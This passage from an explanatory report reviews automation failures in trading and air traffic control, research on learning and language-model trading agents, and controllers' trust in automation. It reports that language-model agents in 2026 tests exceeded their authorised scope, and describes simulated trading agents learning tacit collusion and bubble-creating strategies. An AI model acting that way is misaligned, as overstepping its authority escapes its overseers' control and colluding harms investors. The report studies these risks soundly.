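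Knight's orders also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors received better prices than they otherwise would have, and others received worse ones. Their programs could not detect that Knight's orders were a mistake.

Unlike the selling algorithm in the Flash Crash, the eighth server clearly departed from its specification, since no customer had asked Knight to keep buying after an order was complete. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the accident by having a second person check the installation or by retesting Power Peg in 2005. It also criticised Knight for repairing past faults too narrowly. In October 2011, one of the firm's trading desks had used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not check whether its other systems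 could also send mistaken orders. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control their access to markets.

### The Überlingen collision of 1 July 2002

Two aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots had approached each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet. The sky was clear and both aircraft carried TCAS.

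A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and he was also guiding a delayed airliner towards a nearby airport. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, sets out what followed, in universal time:

| Time | Event |
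|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew radios that it is making a TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
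| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed that TCAS and the controller were giving them opposite instructions. "It says 'climb'", the co-pilot remarked, and a colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down. They continued to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended, so both aircraft lost 1,110 feet and collided.

The controller's plan and the TCAS plan could each have worked. If the Boeing had stayed level and the controller had acted earlier, the Tupolev would have passed safely underneath. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have passed above. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Timing probably mattered too, because the controller spoke seven seconds before TCAS gave its instruction, and the Tupolev's crew had already begun to follow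 his. He did not know what TCAS had instructed either crew to do because his screen did not show it.

The two TCAS units met their specification by giving the crews opposite instructions. The controller did not meet his, because he did not keep the aircraft separated. It is harder to say whether the Tupolev's crew met theirs. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that international rules on how pilots should respond to TCAS were ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. The controller's employer, Skyguide, accepted the investigators' finding that it had not run its training and safety management properly.

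The accident changed the rules and the equipment. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, made clear that pilots should follow a TCAS instruction over a controller's. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, from the pilot-written website Code7700, notes that crews trained on TCAS in the United States were already doing this.

Engineers also changed how TCAS responds when one crew disobeys. The version on board in 2002 could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but not reliably when both aircraft were moving in the same direction at nearly the same height. A later version, 7.1, checks whether each aircraft is responding as instructed and, if one is not, can reverse the instruction to the crew that is obeying. In the same situation today, the Boeing's crew might be told to climb. European rules required airliners to carry this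 version by December 2015.

The new rule specifies which instruction pilots must follow, and the new software gives them some protection if they follow the wrong one. The software was still worth having after ICAO clarified the rule, because pilots under pressure can make mistakes.

### The British flight-planning failure of 28 August 2023

In August 2023, software at NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over Britain, could not process one unusual flight plan. The failure disrupted travel for about 700,000 passengers. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British aviation, commissioned an independent panel to examine it. The panel published its conclusions in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

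The software prepares the data that controllers need from incoming flight plans. A plan describes a route partly as a list of waypoints, which are named positions that an aircraft passes over. This plan contained two different waypoints with the same name, both outside British airspace, according to Airport Industry-News' *UK Civil Aviation Authority to review of NATS technical failure*.

A program can misread a route when two waypoints share a name. In a simplified example, the program has to find the part of a route that lies over Britain. It finds where the aircraft enters British airspace, then searches the route's list of waypoints for X, which is near the exit. The route also passes over another waypoint named X on a different continent, hours earlier. If the program picks that one, the aircraft seems to leave Britain before it arrives, and the program has no sensible data to give the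 controllers.

The software treated the problem as a critical exception, an error after which a program stops because it cannot safely continue. Such a rule is reasonable because a controller who received the wrong route might direct an aircraft into danger. But the response was out of proportion to the fault, since the program could have set one plan aside for a person to examine. Automatic processing stopped for every flight, and staff had to enter plans by hand. They could do this for only a fraction of normal traffic, so NATS restricted the number of flights.

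About 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours and another 300,000 had shorter delays, according to Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. Controllers could still see and speak to aircraft in the air, so the failure caused disruption rather than a collision. It resembled a trading halt more than most aviation failures do, because NATS could reduce traffic by keeping aircraft on the ground.

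Engineers often protect important equipment with a standby unit. This works well against a broken disk or power supply, because the same part is unlikely to break in both units at once. But a standby that runs the same software gives no protection against a fault like this one, because it would receive the same plan, carry out the same steps and stop too. Two programs written by separate teams might have done better, though separate teams also tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

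The program violated its specification if its designers required it to process every valid flight plan. If they instead required it to stop whenever it received data it could not interpret, it followed its specification, but they had underestimated how much harm stopping would do. NATS's first remedies addressed both possibilities. Airport Technology reported that the company added filters to keep similar plans out, wrote an instruction for restarting the system quickly and asked the manufacturer for a permanent change to the software.

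### The Washington collision of 29 January 2025

An American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found no single cause.

A published helicopter route ran along the river beneath the approach to one of the runways. The route left at most 75 feet between a helicopter and a landing aircraft, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy explained in KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026). An instrument fault probably made the helicopter's crew think they were 100 feet lower than they were. That error was larger than the gap, so a crew that believed it was flying at the permitted height could have been level with the jet.

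People were supposed to make up for that narrow gap by watching for other aircraft. The controller warned the helicopter's crew about the jet, and they replied that they could see it, but they may have been looking at a different aircraft, according to WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026). The controller then told them to pass behind the jet, but another radio transmission blocked part of the message. He was also doing two jobs, because the tower had combined the helicopter position with another.

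AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains that the jet's TCAS worked as designed but did not tell the pilots to climb or descend, because the aircraft was too low. TCAS gave such instructions at Überlingen, but designers suppress them below roughly 1,000 feet. A descent that close to the ground could cause a crash, and equipment near a busy airport would often react to aircraft that posed no danger. On final approach, TCAS can only alert the crew to look for traffic.

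The helicopter had no integrated system to warn its crew of other aircraft. NTSB investigators simulated what might have happened with ACAS Xr, the helicopter version of a newer family of collision avoidance systems. The NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that ACAS Xr cut the risk of a near collision by more than half, without any change to the heights at which the jet's TCAS stops sounding alerts. A substantial part of the risk could remain, however, and the result comes from a system still in development and depends on how the simulated pilots responded.

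TCAS worked as specified in Washington. The helicopter flew above its permitted height, probably without its crew knowing. The controller did not give the safety alerts his procedures required. Homendy was most critical of the FAA, which was supposed to review helicopter routes every year but produced no evidence that it had done so recently.

Officials changed the helicopter routes within weeks. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, but it cannot force anyone to adopt them. Some proposals went to Congress, where the House and the Senate each produced a safety bill. In July 2026 the board was still urging the two chambers to agree on one (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). The Army's own investigation, which followed that October, cited missed radio transmissions, altitude discrepancies and gaps in the oversight of military aviation safety (Ryan,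 2026, *Army Report IDs Failures in DCA Midair Collision*).

### What a proof about one program would have caught

Each accident had several causes, but one kind was most important in each. "Shared design" here means that many activities depend on the same software and so fail for the same reason:

| Accident | Main kind of cause | Would a proof about one program have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Interaction | No |
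| Knight Capital | Deployment | Only a proof about the retired code |
| Überlingen | Conflicting authority | No |
| British flight-planning failure | Shared design | Yes, if the model allowed repeated waypoint names |
| Washington | Interaction | No |

The British failure is the strongest argument for formal verification. Engineers could have tried to prove that, for every permitted flight plan, the program either finds the British part of the route or sets the plan aside and continues. The proof would have failed, and a verification tool might have produced a plan with a repeated waypoint name as a counterexample. Testers were unlikely to come across such a rare plan by chance. But an engineer who assumed in the model that every waypoint had a unique name would have completed the proof and left the fault in place.

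Knight could probably have proved its new code correct, since that code worked on seven servers, but the accident happened on the eighth, where the code was missing. An attempt to prove that Power Peg never trades more shares than the customer ordered would have failed, but Knight had little reason to verify a function it thought it had retired. Comparing the files on the eight servers would have taken much less work. It would also have checked that the machines were running the code in question, which a proof about source code assumes.

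Before the Flash Crash, engineers could have proved that the fund's selling algorithm kept to its 9% target, and the market could still have crashed. A more useful proof would need both a specification that includes the price and a model of how other traders respond. The fund could have written the specification, but it did not know how its competitors' programs worked.

A proof about TCAS can show that two aircraft will miss each other if both crews follow its instructions, and proofs about collision avoidance often depend on such assumptions about people. The assumption failed at Überlingen, where one crew obeyed a controller instead. A model checker could reach that collision in a few steps, but only if someone had thought to include the controller in the model. In Washington, a proof about the jet's equipment would have confirmed that it gives no instruction to climb or descend near the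 ground. Only someone who examined the route and the helicopter's instruments together would have seen that the 100-foot error was larger than the 75-foot gap.

Engineers can learn from near misses which assumptions are unsafe before people die. In January 2001, 17 months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft almost collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of its TCAS. In the years before the Washington collision, the FAA had reports in its own systems of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft, and controllers at the airport had repeatedly complained about the route.

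## What changes when the agents learn or run on language models?

The selling algorithm in the Flash Crash was programmed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, a rule its owner could have looked up. A learning agent has no such rule in its code. Its designers choose a goal and a training procedure, and the agent learns how to behave by trying actions and recording how well they work.

An engineer who reads a learning agent's code can see how it learns, but not what it will do. A very simple agent stores what it has learned in a table of numbers that a person could check. A neural network spreads it over millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a rule on its own, although engineers can sometimes prove properties of a trained network.

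An agent that keeps learning while it trades soon differs from the version that was tested and approved. The firm can stop the learning before release, but then the agent cannot adapt when the market changes.

An agent that runs on a language model sends the model a written description of its situation and acts on the reply. Even if the agent does not learn from its own trades, a firm can change its behaviour by rewording one sentence of the instructions, and the supplier can change it by updating the model. In some tests in 2026, language-model agents also exceeded their authorised scope.

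### How Q-learning works

Much of the research on learning traders uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards and penalties. The agent keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a state (what it can observe) and an action (what it can do). The entry, called a Q-value, estimates how much profit the action will bring in that state, including later profits that depend on it. After each action the agent updates one entry:

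Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q_old(s, a) + α × [π + ρ × max Q_old(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a the action, π the profit the agent has just made and s′ the state it is in now. The last term is the highest estimate for any action a′ in the new state. The discount factor ρ sets how much later profits count, and α sets how quickly new experience replaces old.

Suppose an agent estimates that an order is worth £1,000. It places the order, makes £180, and estimates that its best option in the new state is worth £1,100. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the new estimate for the order is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (180 + 0.9 × 1,100), or £1,017.

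The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it explores, meaning that it picks an action at random, because it would otherwise never find out whether an action it has neglected is better. Designers usually make exploration rarer as training goes on.

The rule has no term for other agents, which affect the result only through the profit and the next state. If those agents are learning too, the right answer keeps changing. Goldstein (2026), a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued at a European Central Bank (ECB) forum that groups of learning agents are hard to analyse with theory and that market data on them is scarce. He and his colleagues therefore simulate these groups.

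### Collusion without communication

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) built an artificial market to see whether learning agents would compete. In each round, a new asset trades and then expires at its true value. Two or more speculators know that value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell at random, and another group of investors ignores news and buys less as the price rises. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but cannot tell them apart. It sets a price that balances pricing errors against the cost of holding inventory.

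Each speculator is a separate Q-learning agent. It observes the current asset's value and the last round's value and price, then decides how much to trade. It cannot send messages, and it has no information about who its rivals are or how its profits arise.

A simplified case with two speculators shows what they could gain by holding back. Suppose an asset is worth £1.20 more than its starting price, and each share they buy raises the price by a tenth of a penny:

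| Orders | Rise in price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 400 | £0.80 | £160 | £160 |
| Both buy 300 | £0.60 | £180 | £180 |
| A buys 450, B buys 300 | £0.75 | £202.50 | £135 |

Economists would expect competitors to end up at 400 shares each, because neither can then gain by changing only its own order. Both would earn more at 300 each, but either could then earn still more by buying 450, at the other's expense.

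Across a wide range of conditions, the agents in the experiments learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, and they made more than competitive profits. Dou and colleagues found two separate mechanisms behind this behavior.

The one they call "artificial intelligence" depends on price triggers. It appears when there is little random trading and many investors ignore the news, so that the price reveals how the speculators behaved. In the table, a rise of 60p means both held back, and a rise of 75p means one did not. The agents learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price change and aggressively after a large one. An agent that takes extra profit in one round therefore faces aggressive trading in the next, which reduces its profit.

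The agents learn this punishment without being programmed to use it. Early in training, when they often act at random, aggressive orders are profitable, so the agents estimate their value as high. As the agents explore less, they all trade aggressively at once, and those estimates fall. Through occasional experiments, they then find that cautious trading earns more after a moderate price change. If every agent is cautious, the next price change is also moderate, so the agents stay cautious.

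With heavy random trading, agents can no longer tell from the price who did what, and the triggers stop working. The agents still made excess profits, this time through a learning error that the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose noise traders in the example also buy 600 shares, which adds 60p to the price. Two agents that each bought 400 shares then lose £80 each, while two that each bought 300 break even. If the noise traders sell 600 shares instead, the agents that bought 400 make £400 each, and those that bought 300 make £360 each.

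After a few large losses, an agent rates aggressive trading as a bad choice and stops doing it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Lucky wins don't have this lasting effect because the agent repeats the action, and average results bring the estimate back down. Random swings affect large orders more, so agents abandon them more often than they should. Each agent profits from this mistake because the others also hold back.

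| | Price triggers | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical conditions | Little random trading, many investors who ignore news | Heavy random trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| Why agents hold back | Aggression brings a spell of aggressive trading by all | Agents underestimate what aggression would earn |
| Effect of more random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

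Under either mechanism, prices carry less information about what assets are worth, and other investors find it harder to trade without moving the price. Testing the agents one at a time would not expose the problem, because each seeks profit with orders that look lawful. A backtest would also miss it, because the rivals in recorded data cannot retaliate.

Not everyone agrees that this is collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages, and asked how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. The objection is stronger against the learning error, which is closer to a shared mistake, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier definition in the field might exclude it. It is weaker against price triggers, because human cartels also hold together by punishing members who deviate. The label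 doesn't change what an investor on the other side of the trades pays, but it matters most to prosecutors, who look for communication or shared intent under competition law and would find neither here.

### Agents that plan ahead

The agents in that study collude by trading less. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), later work from the same group, gives the agents a planning module that works out how today's trades will affect tomorrow's opportunities, and they learn to do harm by trading more. It also adds investors who buy because a price has been rising, and limits the money available to traders who would normally bet against a price that is too high.

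The planning agents buy aggressively at the same time. The rising price attracts the trend followers, who push it higher, and the planning agents then sell to them together. This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion because once the price is far too high, each agent would do better by selling before the others. Punishing an agent that deviates is also difficult, since it has little profit to lose if no bubble forms. The agents nevertheless found strategies that overcame both obstacles without communicating. Where trend following was strong, they settled on creating and exploiting bubbles.

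Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) brought the research to a wider audience in October. If real agents behaved this way, regulators would have a harder case than the one against Sarao, the trader who admitted spoofing. Sarao meant to deceive other traders, but the owner of a planning agent might have asked only for profit.

### A run on a simulated fund

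Agents that learn together do not always benefit from it. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI agents decide whether to withdraw their money from an investment fund. The ECB published the paper in May 2026, but the views in it are the researchers' own.

Fifty investors hold one share each, and 30 of them are AI agents that choose whether to redeem. Redeeming brings £1 now (the paper uses no currency). Staying brings up to twice that later, depending on θ, a number from 0 to 1 for the strength of the economy. The fund has to sell £1.25 of assets for every £1 it pays out early, so each withdrawal leaves less for those who remain. If W others redeem, an investor who stays receives

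(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

At θ = 0.7, staying pays £1.40 if nobody else redeems but only about £0.92 if all 29 other agents redeem, so an investor does best by doing what the others do. Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when θ is above about 0.77.

The researchers trained Q-learning agents for 500,000 rounds and compared them with agents that ran on DeepSeek's R1 language model. Both kinds chose correctly when θ was very low or very high. In between, the Q-learning agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above, while some of the language-model agents redeemed and others stayed.

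The agents split even though they used the same model and instructions, with the randomness setting at zero. The researchers had another language model sort the agents' written reasoning. Some agents expected the others to stay, some expected them to redeem, and some considered both equally likely. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make their reasoning diverge, so a tester who examined one copy could not have been sure what an identical copy would do.

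The researchers then added the risk of default, so that the fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This left the average return unchanged. The language-model agents calculated the average and behaved as before. The Q-learning agents redeemed at almost every level of θ, including levels where staying was better whatever the other agents did.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect": someone who has been burned once avoids the stove even when it is cold. At θ = 0.8, if nobody redeems, staying pays £2 four times in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of £1.60. In this experiment α was 0.1 and the update had no term for later profits, so each default cut an agent's estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row reduce an estimate of £1.60 to £0.94, less than the certain £1 from redeeming. The chance that five given rounds all end in default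 is only 1 in 3,125, but an agent meets this value of θ about 20,000 times in training.

After that, the agent stays only when it explores, which happens less and less often. Its withdrawals also hurt the other agents. If all the others redeem, a good round pays an agent that stays £1.31 instead of £2, which raises an estimate of £0.94 to only £0.98. Staying would still earn £1.05 on average, but the agent now stays too rarely to learn this.

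The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, calls the result "lose-lose", in contrast to collusion, where the agents at least profit. So learning agents can coordinate on an outcome that harms other investors or on one that harms themselves, and the goal their designers gave them does not determine which.

The agents' information also affected their behavior. When there was no default risk and each language-model agent received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, all the agents reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and the group behaved much as economic theory predicts. The Q-learning agents redeemed too often when the readings were imprecise, but they no longer all moved together because they were responding to different readings.

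### When one sound limit triggers the next

A market can also fall into a chain of selling in which no agent learns anything wrong. Suppose five funds each hold a large block of the same share, which trades at £100. Each fund's agent sells the whole block if the price falls to a set limit, a normal precaution against larger losses. With few buyers about, each sale lowers the price by £2.50. Bad news then takes the price to £97:

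| Fund | Its limit | Price that triggers the sale | Price after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £97 | £97.00 | £94.50 |
| B | £95 | £94.50 | £92.00 |
| C | £93 | £92.00 | £89.50 |
| D | £91 | £89.50 | £87.00 |
| E | £89 | £87.00 | £84.50 |

The 3% fall has become a 15.5% fall, and every agent obeyed its limit. This is herding, when many traders or trading agents buy or sell the same thing at the same time. If the limits had been £3 apart, fund B's limit would have been £94. Fund A's sale would have left the price at £94.50, above that limit, and the selling would have stopped.

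A regulator could in principle collect the five limits from rule-based agents and notice that they were too close together, but learning agents may have no stated limit to collect. Agents trained on the same price history might also learn to sell at similar points, even if their designers never consulted each other. Danielsson (2024) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that common data and greater speed would make financial crises faster and more severe.

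### What central bankers fear

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, set out the concern in a speech, *Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024). He discussed "deep trading agents", neural networks that both choose and carry out trading strategies. He stressed that he was describing a possible future and that trading firms were being cautious.

Hall expected investors to move money to whichever agents performed best, until most of the market relied on similar models. As more money goes into the same trades, profits shrink, and firms borrow more to keep their returns up. A small shock can then force many of them to sell at once. He compared this with the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, after others had adopted similar methods.

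He also feared that individual agents would be brittle. Researchers have shown that a neural network can label a panda as a gibbon after a change to the image too slight for a person to notice. A tiny price movement might likewise turn a buy signal into a sell signal, and a human supervisor could not easily tell whether the agent had made an error or found something real. Another danger was that an agent might learn to profit from other traders' forced sales and so worsen a fall in prices.

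Hall wanted firms to train agents on deliberately difficult cases, give them internal loss limits and keep a human supervisor with a kill switch. He thought it might be safer to use neural networks to discover trading signals and simpler programs to act on them, and he understood that some firms already did this.

By November 2026, when the full Financial Policy Committee warned about interacting agents, his list of dangers included collusion among autonomous agents and a threat to the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). According to CNA, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar fears on 16 November about herd-like trading and self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets. He added that even legitimate agents acting for bank customers could speed up a bank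 run.

CNA also reported that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey cited AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about trading agents, because respondents were also thinking of cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a possible fall in those companies' share prices.

### How much the simulations say about real markets

These warnings rest mostly on theory and simulation. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues describe their experiments as qualitative and as a "proof-of-concept". All their speculators ran the same algorithm with the same settings, which the researchers say helps collusion but is not strictly necessary. Real trading firms differ in their methods, data and time horizons. They also monitor their agents, and would probably replace one that kept withdrawing from a sound fund.

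Dou and colleagues reply that firms may come to use similar algorithms anyway, because they build on the same underlying models. They also argue that no firm would gain from adopting a better algorithm, since its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would disappear. The history of trading makes this second argument doubtful. Hall recalled that traders raced to react first to economic announcements, until machines became so fast that people gave up. Firms joined that race even though it eroded their own profits, and they might do the same with learning agents.

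It is also unclear how common such agents are. The ECB summary attributes 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets to algorithms based on machine learning. That is hard to reconcile with the Bank of England's survey, in which at most 9% of respondents let AI agents execute trades or planned to. The ECB figure may include many programs that follow fixed rules.

Varied agents might instead steady a market. Hall accepted that herding was "not guaranteed" and that AI traders might be as diverse as human ones. The fund experiment gives this some support. Disagreement among the language-model agents prevented a complete run at intermediate values of θ, and differing information kept the Q-learning agents from all redeeming together. One of the researchers told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that language models were the safer choice for financial stability but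 less predictable.

Relying on this variety would be risky. The agents disagreed because the single model behind them happened to vary between several lines of reasoning, and a different model, or a clearer hint in the instructions, might have led all 30 to the same decision. Disagreement among identical copies is also a problem for a firm that needs to know what its own agent will do. The simulations show that agents with sensible goals and no means of communicating can produce collusion or a run, but they cannot show how often this would happen in a real market.

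### Learning agents that keep aircraft apart

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train agents for air traffic control. These agents learn from penalties rather than profit. An agent receives a penalty when two aircraft come too close, and sometimes a smaller one for delays or unnecessary instructions. Over many simulated flights, it learns which changes of speed, heading or altitude avoid the penalties.

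In *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019), Brittain and Wei treated each aircraft as an agent that could adjust its speed. All the agents used copies of one neural network. In very dense simulated traffic, they resolved 99.97% of conflicts where routes crossed and every conflict where routes merged.

Three failures in 10,000 conflicts is a good result for a simulation, but an air traffic control service would need a much lower rate. The earlier illustration of a collision avoidance system allowed less than one failure in 10,000 dangerous encounters. The two rates are not directly comparable because aircraft that lose separation usually still miss each other, and TCAS offers further protection. But conflicts are far more common than near collisions, so even a small share of failures would cause frequent emergencies for controllers and pilots.

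Aircraft that run copies of one network can anticipate one another's actions, much as two TCAS units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. In markets, by contrast, central bankers fear that trading agents that behave alike may all sell at once. The benefit for aircraft shrinks when some have human pilots or different software. A flaw in the shared network would also affect every aircraft at once, as the flaw in the British flight-planning software affected every flight plan.

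In Britain, Project Bluebird is working towards AI agents that could control a section of real airspace. NATS, the company whose flight-planning software failed in 2023, runs the project with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The partners have built a digital twin of British airspace, a simulation based on real traffic, for agents to practise in. The twin is probabilistic, which means it produces a range of possible flights instead of a single prediction. Controllers do not know exactly how heavy an airliner is, and heavier ones climb more slowly. An agent trained on perfectly predictable aircraft might therefore leave too little room for one that climbs more slowly than expected.

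A natural step between simulation and control is a shadow trial, in which the agent receives live traffic data and issues instructions that no pilot hears. Engineers can compare its choices with the controller's at no risk to passengers. But a shadow trial, like a backtest, can't show what would have happened if the agent's choices had been carried out. If the agent would have turned an aircraft that the controller left alone, the real aircraft flies straight on. Engineers can copy the live situation into the digital twin and let the agent continue from there, but the result then depends on how well the simulated aircraft and pilots match real ones, which engineers can check against recorded flights.

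## When do controllers and traders trust an automated agent?

Even if an agent did well in a digital twin, people would still decide whether to act on each of its suggestions. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches the agent's trustworthiness. People with calibrated trust rely on the agent where it works well and check or overrule it where it does not.

### Relying too much and too little

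*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes two errors people make in relying on automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, as when a traffic manager approves a plan without noticing that the forecast behind it is poor. Disuse is relying on it too little, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen when they followed the controller instead of TCAS.

Lee and See (2004) added in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. A controller with too many aircraft may use a tool they distrust because they have no time to do the task themselves. Another may leave a trusted tool switched off because they enjoy doing the task.

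Trust that is right on average can still be wrong about particular suggestions. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are good:

| What the controller does | Good suggestions rejected | Bad suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 |
| Accepts 90 at random | 9 | 9 |
| Recognises and rejects the bad ones | 0 | 0 |

An acceptance rate alone cannot show whether a controller's trust is well placed. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are good. A controller who accepts 90 at random has an acceptance rate equal to the tool's success rate, but on average acts on nine of the ten bad suggestions.

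### What controllers rely on now

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, studied how trust works in two British operations rooms before any AI agents were introduced. They watched controllers at work, then interviewed controllers to check their understanding. This method, ethnography, can reveal habits that people would not think to mention.

The study found three kinds of trust, in colleagues, in institutions and in tools. Controllers work in watches, teams that regularly share shifts, and so get to know one another's styles. With an experienced colleague, a controller may leave some arrangements for handing over aircraft unspoken and use shortcuts that save time and fuel. With someone unfamiliar or newly qualified, the controller works more formally and states their intentions. Trust in the institution gives controllers a minimum level of trust even in strangers,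 who have passed the training and checks that the job requires.

Controllers' trust in tools is also conditional. One tool predicts conflicts from the clearances that controllers have issued, and they could not manage today's traffic without such help. But they learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases it handles badly. They know roughly how it works, and when in doubt they compare it with their other tools. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

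Suppose the tool shows no conflict between a climbing aircraft and another crossing its path. A controller who knows that the prediction assumes a normal climb rate might check the radar, see that the aircraft is climbing slowly, and turn it.

A learning agent would make some of these checks harder. The cases in which it behaves unusually might change whenever engineers retrained it, so what colleagues had learned about the old version could mislead them. Few controllers could work out why a neural network selected one turn over another, but they could still use other tools to check whether the turn was safe.

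This short paper does not give the number of controllers or the length of the observation, though a fuller account is in preparation. The paper describes trust in present tools well, but its claims about future agents are inferences. Procter is also affiliated with the Alan Turing Institute, a partner in Project Bluebird, although the paper is cautious about the agents that the project's researchers hope to build.

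### Two ways for an agent to join the team

Procter and Rouncefield describe two possible arrangements. The agent could control the sector while a controller supervises and intervenes when necessary, or the controller could stay in control and accept or reject actions the agent recommends.

Misuse is likely to do more harm when the agent is in control, because a bad instruction may take effect if a tired supervisor misses it, while a recommendation has no effect unless someone notices it.

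Supervising an agent could also erode the skills that a supervisor needs. Controllers in Britain must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. If time spent supervising an agent counted, they could stay qualified with much less practice at the job they would have to take over when the agent failed; otherwise, they would need separate hours of hands-on work. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles, keeping some hands-on controlling, and training people in the agent's methods and limits.

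Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) found that controllers valued automation that removed boring, standardised tasks and kept them mentally challenged. An agent that ran the sector would take over much of the challenging work and leave controllers to watch. An agent that only recommends actions avoids this, provided that controllers keep thinking about each recommendation.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

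One possible reason for disuse is that a machine solves problems differently from the person it advises. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested this with 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland. They needed a machine that solved conflicts exactly as each controller would, but none existed, so they used recordings of the controllers themselves.

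In the first week, the controllers handled short simulated scenarios, each with one planned conflict between two aircraft. The researchers had built four basic scenarios and rotated each into four versions with different waypoint names, so the controllers wouldn't recognise them. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the controllers' recorded solutions into advice.

The controllers then returned and met the scenarios again, this time with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half was a colleague's different but workable one. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, and they said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions. They received 512 pieces of advice in all:

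| Condition | Advice accepted |
|---|---|
| Controller's own earlier solution | 75.0% |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% |
| Busier traffic | 74.6% |
| Lighter traffic | 57.0% |

The controllers also responded faster to their own solutions, averaging 4.9 seconds instead of 5.9. If the source of the advice made no difference, a gap in acceptance at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance in only about 1 in 200 such experiments.

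Busy traffic raised controllers' acceptance of the advice almost as much as familiarity did. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If so, human review may be weakest in heavy traffic. But the experiment included only workable advice, so it does not show whether busy controllers would accept dangerous advice as readily.

If the controller did nothing, the advice lapsed in some runs and took effect automatically in others. There was no observed difference in acceptance between the two, probably because controllers nearly always answered in time. A supervisor watching an agent for hours might be slower to answer.

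The controllers rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions, or one in four. (TU Delft's page on the follow-up project, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61.) Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in a study of 14 Swedish controllers and trainees, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

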